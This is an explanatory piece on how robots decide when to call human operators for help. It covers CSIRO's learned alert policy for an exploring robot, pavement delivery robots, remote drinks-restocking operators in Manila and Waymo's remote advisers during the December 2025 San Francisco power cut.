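The group's 2025 study showed how much the help people give can vary. Jiang and colleagues used a recording of the simulated robot, which played until somebody stepped in, so all 27 participants watched the same mistakes. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced. The researchers defined the right moment to step in as ten seconds after the robot got stuck.

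Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still near a wall. People with more experience gave the robot longer to free itself. Even so, one experienced operator thought afterwards that waiting a little longer would have let the robot correct its own mistake.

The groups also differed in how they set waypoints, which have a direction as well as a position. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the trouble, while the others often got the direction wrong, which led to detours. In one of the four tunnels, the robot explored more alone than with help. It made good progress there until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

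Confidence was a poor guide to the quality of the help. People with moderate experience gave better help than novices but rated their confidence at only 4.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.0 for the novices. Only 19 of the 27 answered this question. A robot would therefore do better to judge help by its results than by how sure the operator is. According to CSIRO's project page, *Learning from Human-Collaborator Actions*, one purpose of collecting the data was to train a model to tell good interventions from bad ones.

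Even very experienced operators sometimes do harm. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed two operators who had each worked on about a hundred missions with CSIRO's robots. One recalled a cave run when the operators distrusted the software and took control, causing the robots to roll over and get damaged. An operator also said that a bad mood made him want to step in more often.

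### Fixed limits for a stuck robot

The simplest way to detect a stuck robot is to set limits on distance and time. Jiang and colleagues used two such rules as a baseline in the 2026 study. The first raises an alert when the robot moves less than 0.04 m for more than 12 seconds. The second raises an alert when the robot explores nothing new for 10 seconds, which catches a robot that keeps moving through areas it has already explored.

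Other systems use different limits. By default, the *PoseProgressChecker* in Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, requires a robot to move half a metre or turn about 29 degrees within 10 seconds. A robot that creeps 20 cm over rubble in 10 seconds without turning fails this check but satisfies CSIRO's first rule.

Jiang and colleagues chose their limits by trying many combinations on a separate set of runs, which makes the baseline reasonably fair. But tuning cannot make the rules reliably distinguish a robot that has paused to plan its route from one wedged against a rock, because both may move less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. A shorter time limit causes more false requests from paused robots, while a longer one delays help for stuck robots. Like the station robot's hand-written triggers, these rules also leave out whether the operator can help.

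### What the robot learns to predict

The learned policy replaces the fixed limits with a neural network that repeatedly chooses between calling the operator and carrying on. Its inputs include the robot's speed, its changes of position, the area explored and the time since the last alert. It also receives a series of costmaps, which are local maps that mark how difficult or risky each spot is to cross. The network needs the recent history because a robot that is slowing to a stop can have the same speed as one that has just started moving again.

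The network uses these inputs to predict two scores between 0 and 1. The first is how well the robot will progress alone. The researchers trained this prediction on parts of recorded runs in which the robot explored by itself, leaving out the time it spent driving to an operator's waypoint. The second is how much an intervention would help, which they measured by how much the explored area grew after someone stepped in.

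The robot decides whether to call by using a third output, which estimates the long-term value of each choice, rather than by using these two scores directly. It takes the choice with the higher value. The researchers trained all three outputs together so that the network would learn features relevant to the decision. This seems to have worked, since alerts in the user study described below were concentrated where predicted progress was low, and among those cases were more frequent where predicted helpfulness was high.

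The values depend on rewards, the points that the researchers assigned to each outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Robot explores new ground in a time step | +1 |
| Robot explores nothing new in a time step | −1 |
| Robot calls, operator steps in, explored area grows | +6 to +11 |
| Robot calls, operator steps in, no progress | −1 |
| Robot calls, nobody steps in, robot progresses anyway | −1 |
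| Robot calls, nobody steps in, robot stays stuck | +1 |

The reward for a successful intervention is

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the growth in explored area. If Δ is in square metres, half a square metre earns 7.2 points, five earn 10.9 and fifty earn 11.0. The formula therefore distinguishes between some progress and none, but hardly between adequate help and excellent help. It also gives the operator credit for ground that the robot might have covered alone.

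Jiang and colleagues' robot is penalized only for useless calls, at one point each, so a useful call carries no penalty however busy the operator is. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) did account for the work that questions cause, for a robot that picks up food for people who need help eating. They used an online study with 106 people, 14 of whom had limited mobility, to predict how much work each question would cause. The robot then weighed this work against the benefit of asking.

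### Learning from recorded runs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The value of an action includes later rewards, but they count for less the further away they are. Jiang and colleagues estimate it as

value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV

The r terms are the rewards over the next n steps, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and V is the network's highest value estimate for the situation after those steps.

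Suppose γ is 0.9 and n is 3 (all the numbers here are invented). A stuck robot that carries on alone loses a point at each step and reaches a situation worth 4 points. The value of carrying on is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 4, or 0.2. If the robot calls and the operator frees it, it earns 8, 1 and 1 points and reaches the same situation, for a value of 12.6. If the operator instead sends it into a dead end, it loses a point at each step and reaches a situation worth nothing, for a value of −2.7. Calling is therefore better if the chance of good help is above 19%.

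A program usually learns such values by trial and error, which here would mean interrupting people at thousands of good and bad moments. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by using only previously collected data, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

Jiang and colleagues trained their policy on 134 simulated runs, using the dataset from the 2025 study. In that study, 27 people stepped in once in each of four tunnels, so the dataset contains at most 108 human decisions. To add variety, the researchers generated further interventions with software models that imitate where novices and experts place waypoints. They cut the runs into more than 99,000 training sequences, about 740 per run, so the data are less varied than 99,000 separate runs would be.

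In offline learning, if the robot in the records never called an operator in some situation, the network has to estimate what a call would have achieved. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the robot tends to choose those actions because it picks whichever has the highest estimated value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would then try the action and correct the estimate, but it can't do that with old records.

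Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by lowering the estimates for actions that the records do not support. With two possible actions, one version of their method adds this penalty during training:

ln(e^(value of calling) + e^(value of carrying on)) − value of the recorded action

Suppose the recorded robot carried on, and the network gives carrying on a value of 2. The penalty is 7.0 if the network gives calling a value of 9, but only 0.3 if it gives calling a value of 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, so it lowers the 9 unless the records also contain similar situations in which calling worked well.

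This caution could be a drawback in a robot that needs to ask for help. If the records contain few calls for a particular kind of trouble, the method assigns a lower value to calling for help with it, and the robot may keep trying to solve the problem alone.

### Results with simulated operators

The researchers first tested the policy on new maps in 100 simulated runs. Software imitating experts responded to the alerts in half the runs, and software imitating novices responded in the other half. They compared the policy with the fixed limits and with two simpler methods that also learn from data. One calls the operator when predicted progress is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2. The other, a "contextual bandit" adapted from the work of Banerjee and colleagues, judges each call by its own reward and ignores what happens later.

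| | Fixed limits | Two predictions | Contextual bandit | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, expert help | 199 m² | 219 m² | 224 m² | 232 m² |
| Area explored, novice help | 190 m² | 205 m² | 206 m² | 217 m² |
| Recovery time, expert help | 71 s | 44 s | 39 s | 29 s |
| Recovery time, novice help | 101 s | 64 s | 57 s | 41 s |

The learned policy did best throughout, but the bandit achieved about three quarters of its gain in area with expert help and three fifths with novice help. A team without the data or skill for full reinforcement learning could therefore get much of the benefit from a simpler method.

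Dividing the average area by the area per alert gives a rough number of alerts per run. Under the fixed rules, the robot called a simulated expert about 24 times and a simulated novice about 40 times. It presumably called the novice more because poor help left it in trouble and it soon had to call again. Under the learned policy, it called the expert about 11 times and the novice about 13 times.

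A robot that makes progress after help might have made it anyway. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 random moments from the simulation, each with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). This is good evidence that the simulated help was useful on average. But because the moments were random, it does not show that the learned policy called at better moments than the fixed rules did.

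### Twenty people supervise a Spot robot

In the physical study, 20 people supervised a Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as it explored an outdoor site. Each person had three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed limits and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to accept or reject the robot's labels for pictures of objects it had detected. They decided for themselves whether an alert needed a response.

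| | No alerts | Fixed limits | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² | < 0.001 |
| Number of alerts | | 17.0 | 10.7 | 0.042 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | | 47% | 63% | 0.048 |
| Area explored per alert | | 49.8 m² | 73.1 m² | 0.016 |
| Recovery time | | 14.0 s | 11.0 s | 0.056 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 | < 0.001 |
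| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 | 0.331 |
| Usefulness of alerts | | 5.21 | 5.29 | 0.850 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more area than with fixed ones and 19% more than with none. Fixed alerts added only 27 m² to the area explored without alerts, while learned alerts added 109 m². Workload was 12 points lower with learned alerts than with none, but fixed alerts alone lowered it by nearly 8 points. Participants said that alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly and reminded them to go back to it when they were busy with the pictures, and even a crude alert can do that.

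It is less obvious why the robot explored more with the learned policy. Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful interventions per session with fixed alerts (47% of 17.0) and slightly fewer than seven with learned ones (63% of 10.7). The number of alerts that achieved nothing fell more, from about nine to four. People may have ignored some of those nine, but when they did respond, a bad waypoint would have taken the robot away from exploration that was going well. The learned policy may also have called at moments when help let the robot explore more ground.

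The results for area and workload are the strongest. The p-values for the number of alerts and for useful interventions are just under the usual limit of 0.05. Five measures in the table compare only the two kinds of alert, and none of them has a p-value below 0.01, the limit under a strict correction for testing all five.

Area per alert is a misleading measure because it rises whenever the number of alerts falls. It divides the total area explored, including ground the robot covered without help, by the number of alerts. A robot that called once in ten minutes and explored 569 m², the same area as without alerts, would score 569 m² per alert, nearly eight times as much as the learned policy. The share of alerts followed by a useful intervention is a better measure, but it leaves out the times when the robot needed help and failed to call. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often that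 happened.

Recovery was three seconds faster with learned alerts, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, though it was slightly higher with fixed alerts than with learned ones. The researchers suggest that alerts are easier to understand when the robot has visibly stopped. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as almost equally useful, even though the robot explored much more with one of them. An employer choosing between alert systems should therefore not rely on asking staff which is more useful.

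These results come from one robot doing one task at one site, with no members of the public. The participants were mostly novices from a research institution and a university, so the study shows little about experienced operators, who might gain less because they already notice trouble and know when to wait. The records also do not allow a reliable comparison by type of failure, so the learned alerts might have been much better for a robot going in circles and no better for one stuck against a rock, or the reverse.

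To apply the method to a guide robot, someone would have to collect new data and decide what counts as helpful before the robot could learn to predict it. The search robot can tell whether help worked by checking whether its map has grown, but a guide robot gets little such feedback.

### Requests and the freedom to step in

Even a robot that asks for help well benefits from an operator who can act without being asked. Most participants in the 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues preferred the robot to ask. More experienced participants were more inclined to step in unasked, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that operators need both options.

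A request from the robot helps when the operator is looking elsewhere or doesn't know the signs of trouble. The operator can also help by stepping in unasked when the robot is working normally but has made a poor choice. In the tunnel where the robot turned back over ground it had already covered, an attentive operator could have seen the mistake at the junction, before the robot lost any time. The fixed limits would have raised an alert only after the robot had explored nothing new for ten seconds.

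The field missions by Robinson and colleagues show that robots can need an operator much more on some missions than on others. In twelve half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane, one operator worked with three or four robots. The operator could direct the robots in six missions, but could only confirm the objects they found in the other six. The teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots alone found 81. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 objects and the robots alone found seven. A narrow gap had kept the robots out of part of the course, and the operator got them through it. In several other pairs, the operator made little or no difference to the number of objects found.

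The operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission, but they rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they were allowed to intervene. They had to keep looking for the few moments when they were needed. One said he couldn't tell that a robot had a motor fault until he checked it and saw that it hadn't moved, and he asked for "more of an alert system".

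After watching the robots work alone, the operators said that the robots were more capable than they had thought, and that they would intervene less often. One recommended that new operators start by watching the robots complete a course unaided. This might help the novices in the 2025 study, who tended to step in too soon, but neither study tested it.

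## Delivery and shelf-stocking robots with remote staff

In Robinson and colleagues' study, operators had to keep checking three or four robots. Companies that run robots in public places have much larger fleets, and their staff often watch the robots as well as answer calls.

### Help on the pavement

Companies such as Starship, Coco and Serve use small wheeled robots to carry food and other goods along pavements. A robot may need a person's help when something blocks its way or when it has to cross a road, and the kind of help it needs differs between the two.

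If rubbish bags leave only a narrow gap beside a wall, the robot can stop, send a picture and ask whether to go through or turn back. An advice request works well here because the bags will still be there ten seconds later. At a crossing, the answer "clear to go" may be wrong by the time it arrives, since a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds. An operator who helps at crossings therefore has to watch live video until the robot reaches the other side, even if the robot steers itself.

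Stopping is the obvious fallback, but it is safe only in some places. A stopped robot is a nuisance on a wide pavement, is in danger halfway across a road, and can keep a wheelchair user from getting off the road if it blocks a dropped kerb. If a robot has tipped over, a remote operator can do little except send somebody to pick it up.

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes delivery robots that seemed to travel unassisted while field operators quietly followed them along their whole routes. The operators also photographed the robots' displays to record figures such as the distance travelled. Like Olly at the station in Singapore, these robots were under constant supervision. This makes any count of calls to remote staff hard to interpret, because a person walking behind the robot can free a stuck wheel before the robot calls for help.

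Shop workers also do some of the work, which a company misses if it counts only its remote operators' time. They enter preparation times, load the food and confirm deliveries in separate apps for the robots. Loading is a planned stop for help, like CoBot-2's stops at the lift. CoBot-2 waited up to five minutes before it emailed anyone, whereas the delivery platforms sent repeated alerts or made automated calls if a shop was slow to respond. One worker said that if she didn't open the lid in time, "the app keeps beeping and we get a call". *Is Robot Labor Labor?* reports that these alerts broke workers' concentration and added to their stress.

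Much of the research on pavement robots concerns the people who meet them. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) lists experiments, surveys about whether people accept the robots, and analyses of YouTube videos of encounters going wrong. Such videos are useful for studying pedestrians but a poor way to judge robots' calls to operators. Someone who films a robot stuck at a kerb for five minutes usually can't tell whether it failed to call, called and got no answer, or got an answer that didn't help. To find out, an investigator would need the company's record of when the robot stopped, when it called and when an operator responded.

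### Where people look when they watch two robots

In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied operators who watch camera feeds continuously instead of waiting for alerts. They used a tool that records where an operator looks and then helps the operator explain why. They want designers to use the results to adapt screens and robot behaviour to each operator. For example, if one hospital robot is doing something risky, the others should not distract the person watching it.

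Twelve people with no experience as operators each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two identical indoor robots, each with an arm. The robots were working in a kitchen or living room, or searching a hallway for a missing person. Each robot had three camera views, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, so six videos played at once. To keep participants engaged, the researchers asked them to talk aloud to the robots. An eye tracker recorded participants' gaze 60 times a second.

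To find out what drew people's eyes from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each activity:

attraction score = share of gaze shifts that arrived during the activity / share of time the activity took up

In an invented example, if a robot's gripper was closing 5% of the time and 10% of the shifts arrived during that time, the score would be 2. If the same robot stood idle 40% of the time and 20% of the shifts arrived then, the score would be 0.5. In the study, precise arm movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing still scored below 1.

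People who rely on watching to catch failures can miss them, because a robot in trouble often stands still and watchers may lose interest. One participant said he got bored when a robot became stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to find a new object. An alert would have drawn his attention back while the robot was stuck.

However, the evidence for this is limited. Participants did not have to detect failures or rescue a robot, and an operator with that responsibility might check a motionless robot more often. Pavement robots also spend most of their time driving or waiting, so they have no working gripper to draw the operator's attention. Zhou and colleagues did not test alerts, live robots or experienced operators, and they suggest that future work combine their method with records of alerts.

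The researchers also ranked the activities by how strongly each attracted a participant's gaze and measured how far the participants' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For actions such as grabbing or carrying, W was 0.24 across all twelve people and between 0.54 and 0.70 within each group of four who had watched the same scenario. Small groups get higher values by chance, about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings and 0.08 for twelve. Converting W to an average correlation between pairs of people corrects for this and gives about 0.17 for everyone and 0.39 to 0.60 within the groups, so people who watched the same scenario did agree more.

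Each person saw a different pair of recordings, and some talked constantly while others spoke only when they noticed a problem. The remaining differences may therefore come from the recordings or from how much people talked, rather than from lasting personal habits. A company would need to test the same operators repeatedly before designing a screen for each of them.

Participants' explanations are less reliable than the eye tracking because they gave them after watching, with the help of replays. One participant could not tell whether the tool had helped him remember or made him "fake remember". Participants still found the tool's summary of their habits plausible, rating it 5.9 out of 7 for being reflective and helpful, but these ratings do not show that it was correct.

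### Drinks shelves in Japan, operators in Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo robotics company, runs robots that refill the drinks shelves of convenience stores. The robot moves along a track in the chilled back room, so customers on the other side of the shelves have little contact with it. Its cameras scan the shelves, and software identifies drinks that are running low and plans how to restock them. According to NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's processors, a separate model detects when a drink has fallen over or off the shelf. An operator can then take control through a virtual-reality headset, so the shop's staff don't have to interrupt their work.

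This handoff suits the task because a remote person can use the robot's arm to pick up a fallen can, and a delay of a few minutes does no harm.

Many of the operators work for Astro Robotics in the Philippines. According to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), the firm aimed to build a team there that could control robots in Japan, so that workers would not have to move abroad. In October 2025, the magazine Rest of World reported on the firm's Manila office. An extract in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* describes around 60 people who controlled robots in over 300 stores and monitored them day and night. Occasionally a robot dropped a can, and an operator put on a headset and used joysticks to recover it.

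Telexistence's *VR Operator*, an undated job advertisement from when the robots served just over 100 stores, lists duties besides recovering cans: checking that all the robots are working, watching stock levels, and ordering a robot to restock when drinks run short. An operator who notices an empty shelf can catch a failure that the robot did not report, but once the shelf is filled, nobody in the shop learns that the robot failed to call.

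In Microsoft's *Telexistence Deploys AI and Remote-Controlled Robots in 300 Convenience Stores, Utilizing Azure* (2025), Telexistence's chief technology officer says that the robot detects and replaces missing drinks automatically, and that remote staff can complete 100% of the stocking if the software fails. The software may therefore have taken over work listed in the older advertisement. The 100% figure is a company's claim about what is possible, and it can't cover every fault, since the advertisement tells operators to pass hardware problems to a repair team.

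### What "4% of the time" might mean

Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises the Rest of World report, states that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each operator manages up to 50 of them. It does not state who counted the failures, over what period, or whether the 4% is a share of drinks, restocking jobs or hours. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* restates the figure as robots working autonomously 96% of the time, which sounds like a share of hours but may only be a loose paraphrase.

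In 2022, before the robots went into 300 stores, NVIDIA said that more than 98% of automatic restocking was successful. This is a supplier's claim, and it too lacks a period or a number of attempts. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the later figure, because the two may count different things. If a restocking run puts out 20 drinks and failures are independent, a 2% failure rate per drink would mean trouble in about a third of runs. Trouble in 4% of runs would mean a failure rate of only about 0.2% per drink.

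The meaning makes a large difference to the operator. Telexistence estimates that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If every store were that busy, an operator would have this much to do:

| Meaning of the failure figure | With 50 robots | With 21 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of drinks | A failure every 43 seconds | A failure every 103 seconds |
| 2% of drinks | A failure every 86 seconds | A failure every 3.4 minutes |
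| 4% of runs of 20 drinks | A failure every 14 minutes | A failure every 34 minutes |
| 4% of each robot's time, day and night | Two robots in trouble at any moment | 0.8 robots in trouble at any moment |

The figure of 21 robots per person is an estimated average. If 60 people each work 40 hours of a 168-hour week, about 14 are on duty at once, so each is responsible for about 21 of the 300 robots. If all 60 worked at the same time, each would have only five. "Up to 50" is therefore probably a maximum, perhaps for a quiet night shift, and not a measured fan-out.

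Staff in the Manila office put on headsets only occasionally, which helps narrow down what the 4% measures. If the robots failed on 4% of 1,000 drinks a day in each of 300 stores, the office would have to handle a new failure every seven seconds. If the figure were a share of each robot's whole day, twelve people would be busy with failures at any moment. The 4% is more likely to be a share of larger jobs, or the stores are much less busy than the estimate assumes.

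Even an exact failure rate would not show how well the robots ask for help. A robot that topples 4% of its drinks might call an operator every time or only half the time, and it might also call when no bottle has fallen. Telexistence does not appear to have published how often its robots miss a needed request or make an unnecessary one, or how long a robot waits for an operator.

### The operators' working conditions

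Outsource Accelerator says the operators earn roughly US$250 to US$315 a month, about the same as call-centre agents. At the top of that range, 60 people would earn a total of $18,900 a month, or $63 for each of 300 stores. The full cost is higher because it includes equipment, management and Astro's profit. Still, such low wages weaken the financial case for reducing false requests, because they lower the cost assigned to each request when calculating whether a robot should ask for help. That cost is the employer's, and it leaves out most of an interruption's effect on the operator.

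One such effect is cybersickness, the nausea and dizziness that a virtual-reality headset can cause. Rest of World identifies it as a risk of the work in Manila, but the summaries do not include how many operators it affects. The risk should depend heavily on how much of a shift operators spend wearing a headset, which is another reason the 4% needs a clear definition.

Continuous use seems to be harder on people. DigiconAsia reports that Tesla's robot operators have worked seven-hour shifts in motion-capture suits and headsets, and have complained of neck and back pain and severe motion sickness. Because these operators control robots for whole shifts, their complaints aren't evidence of how common such symptoms are among people who step in occasionally. They earn US$25 to US$48 an hour, so they make in one or two days what an operator in Manila makes in a month.

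An operator watching 50 robots without a headset can't look at every camera feed at once, and the *Attune* study suggests that motionless robots are easy to neglect. Eye tracking might help an employer design a better screen, but it could also be used to check whether staff are paying attention. Participants in that study raised privacy concerns, and Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting who can see the recordings and deleting them after each session.

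The operators are also helping to automate their own work. Telexistence has a partnership with Physical Intelligence, an American robot software company, to train models on data from its stores, including recordings of remote control (Telexistence, 2025). The companies want the robots to recover by themselves from problems such as drinks that have rolled over inside a shelf. Telexistence had found this recovery hard to automate because the problems happen in so many different ways. Telexistence has since begun trials in some 7-Eleven stores in Tokyo and plans a humanoid for the chain's shops by 2029.

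If the software learns to handle the common failures, operators will get fewer calls and will probably each oversee more robots. The remaining calls will tend to be unusual cases, which take longer to understand and which operators will have had less practice solving.

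## Robotaxis that ask for advice

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with no one at the wheel. When the software may not be able to handle a situation, it can contact remote staff. A car that stops in traffic to wait for a reply blocks the road, whereas stocking a drinks shelf in Tokyo can wait several minutes for an operator in Manila. At most American companies, the remote staff only give advice, and the car keeps control throughout.

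Waymo, the largest of these companies, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its remote staff worked in the Philippines. That month, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how their remote staff helped the vehicles. The replies give the fullest public description of this work, although they leave out most of the figures needed to judge it.

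### Getting past a blocked lane

Suppose a lorry is unloading in front of a Waymo car, and the only way round it is through the oncoming lane. The car's software sends a request, which goes to an available agent trained in that type of question. The agent watches live video from the car's cameras and can suggest a lane or a path, according to a press article filed as testimony with the Oregon Legislature. The car checks the suggestion against its own sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The agent then returns to a shared pool, and their next request may come from a different city.

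Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gives a real example in his February 2026 letter to Markey. An agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room. The agent then suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Waymo relies on its cars to contact agents, rather than having agents watch for trouble. A car contacts an agent when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. It keeps working on the problem while it waits, and McNamara writes that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Most of these calls are therefore false requests. But because the car calls early, an agent may already be looking at the scene when the car does need an answer.

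Some questions, such as whether a car is empty or clean, have little to do with driving. A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

A Waymo car that loses its connection is meant to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar fallback for Aurora's driverless trucks, which would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered.

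### Staff who can drive the car

Tesla's remote staff also start with advice, but they can take direct control as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Before they take over, the software checks the connection and the car's condition. Remote driving lets Tesla move a badly placed car without sending someone to fetch it.

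The speed limit matters because a remote driver sees the road slightly late. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. Tesla did not give Markey a figure for its own delay.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote operators who can drive the cars, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. McNamara writes that nobody had used the tool outside training.

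A car that can refuse advice may also refuse good advice. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a passenger's video of a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped sideways across a road in the middle of a three-point turn. A member of the remote staff said the car was "not taking my suggestion" and fetched another specialist. This is one passenger's account, which the website could not check with Waymo, but it shows a drawback of ruling out remote driving, since a Tesla operator could have tried to steer the car clear at walking pace.

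### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

With 70 agents for 3,000 cars, there are about 43 cars per agent. If each agent helps one car at a time, at most 70 cars, or 2.3%, can get help at once.

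The ratio overstates how many cars each agent looks after, because many of the 3,000 are parked, charging or under repair. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 23,800 miles every hour. At an assumed average of 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 cars were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on one collision.

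The website Human Progress argues that the 43-to-1 ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The figures do show that agents can be helping only a small share of cars at any moment. But they allow for quite frequent requests if each one is short. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which comes to 10.6 seconds for every mile the fleet drives. If agents spend half of their time on requests, the distance between requests depends on how long each one takes:

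| Agent's time per request | Average distance between requests |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | 5.7 miles |
| 60 seconds | 11.3 miles |

A typical ride accounts for about ten miles of driving, including empty miles between passengers. With the same number of staff, a car could therefore occupy an agent's attention several times per ride or less than once, not counting requests that the car resolves before an agent looks at them.

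Waymo knows the true rate because it records requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. McNamara declined to give it, calling it a trade secret, but wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported. Neither Waymo nor its rivals seem to have published a request rate or an error rate since.

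For the average wait for advice, Waymo disclosed only that it was "a matter of seconds". Transmission delay was typically 150 milliseconds one way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second, which Markey's office objects to as a two-thirds increase, would matter for remote driving but makes little difference to advice. Waiting for a free agent can take far longer than either transmission delay.

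### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

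This time, Waymo reports, a "concentrated spike" in requests from its cars led to a backlog, and some late answers added to the congestion. As the outage went on, the company suspended service in the area, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Independent reports confirm the beginning and end of this sequence. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes traffic lights out at major intersections and videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The explanation that the cars were waiting for agents comes from Waymo, according to both Smart Cities Dive (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The explanation is believable, partly because it reflects badly on the company.

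Waymo also reported that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. That figure is weak evidence of how well the service coped unless we also know how many cars stopped and for how long. A car could cross twenty junctions properly and then block the next one for half an hour.

Afterwards, Waymo began sending its whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) confirms that the cars have since received the update.

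### Why normal staffing could not cope

Seventy agents are plenty if the cars need help independently of one another. If a request takes 30 seconds and the usual flow of requests keeps 56 agents busy, the Erlang C formula used earlier for talking robots shows that fewer than one request in twenty would have to wait. The average wait across all requests would be a tenth of a second.

In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent. Imagine that it affects 300 cars, each of which reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving. Other cities still need their 56 agents, so 14 are left, and they can answer 28 requests a minute. The table shows what happens if a car waits at the signal until it gets its answer. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores random variation.)

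| Dark signals at which a car asks | Average wait for an agent | Cars stopped for an answer at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2 minutes | 244 |
| Half | 6.2 minutes | 188 |
| One in five | 0.2 minutes | 20 |
| One in ten | None | 7 |

The service goes from working normally to a near standstill without any change in the cars' driving ability. Adding 14 more agents would still leave a wait of nearly three minutes if the cars asked at every signal, and those agents would have little to do for the rest of the year. If the cars asked at only one signal in five, the wait would almost disappear without hiring anyone.

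A rule for when to ask should therefore account for the queue, because asking is less worthwhile when help is slow, as in the robot-arm example near the beginning. Waymo set its rule when it had few cars and its agents could answer quickly. Its update made the cars ask less often, which was the right change provided they can judge a dark junction by themselves.

The whole fleet also receives the information that the power is out in a single update. Without it, agents would have to send hundreds of replies, each dealing with one car at one junction. The drawback is that a mistake in the update would affect every car that received it, not just the one an agent was advising.

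Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary, according to its reply to Markey. This limits how many passengers set off during a surge but does not help the cars already in traffic.

Those cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet and society at Stanford Law School, noted that this was happening to some robotaxis in San Francisco, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. An agent who sees one car's cameras and answers one car's question would find that hard to do. The queue model above leaves out this blocking, so real delays would be longer than it predicts.

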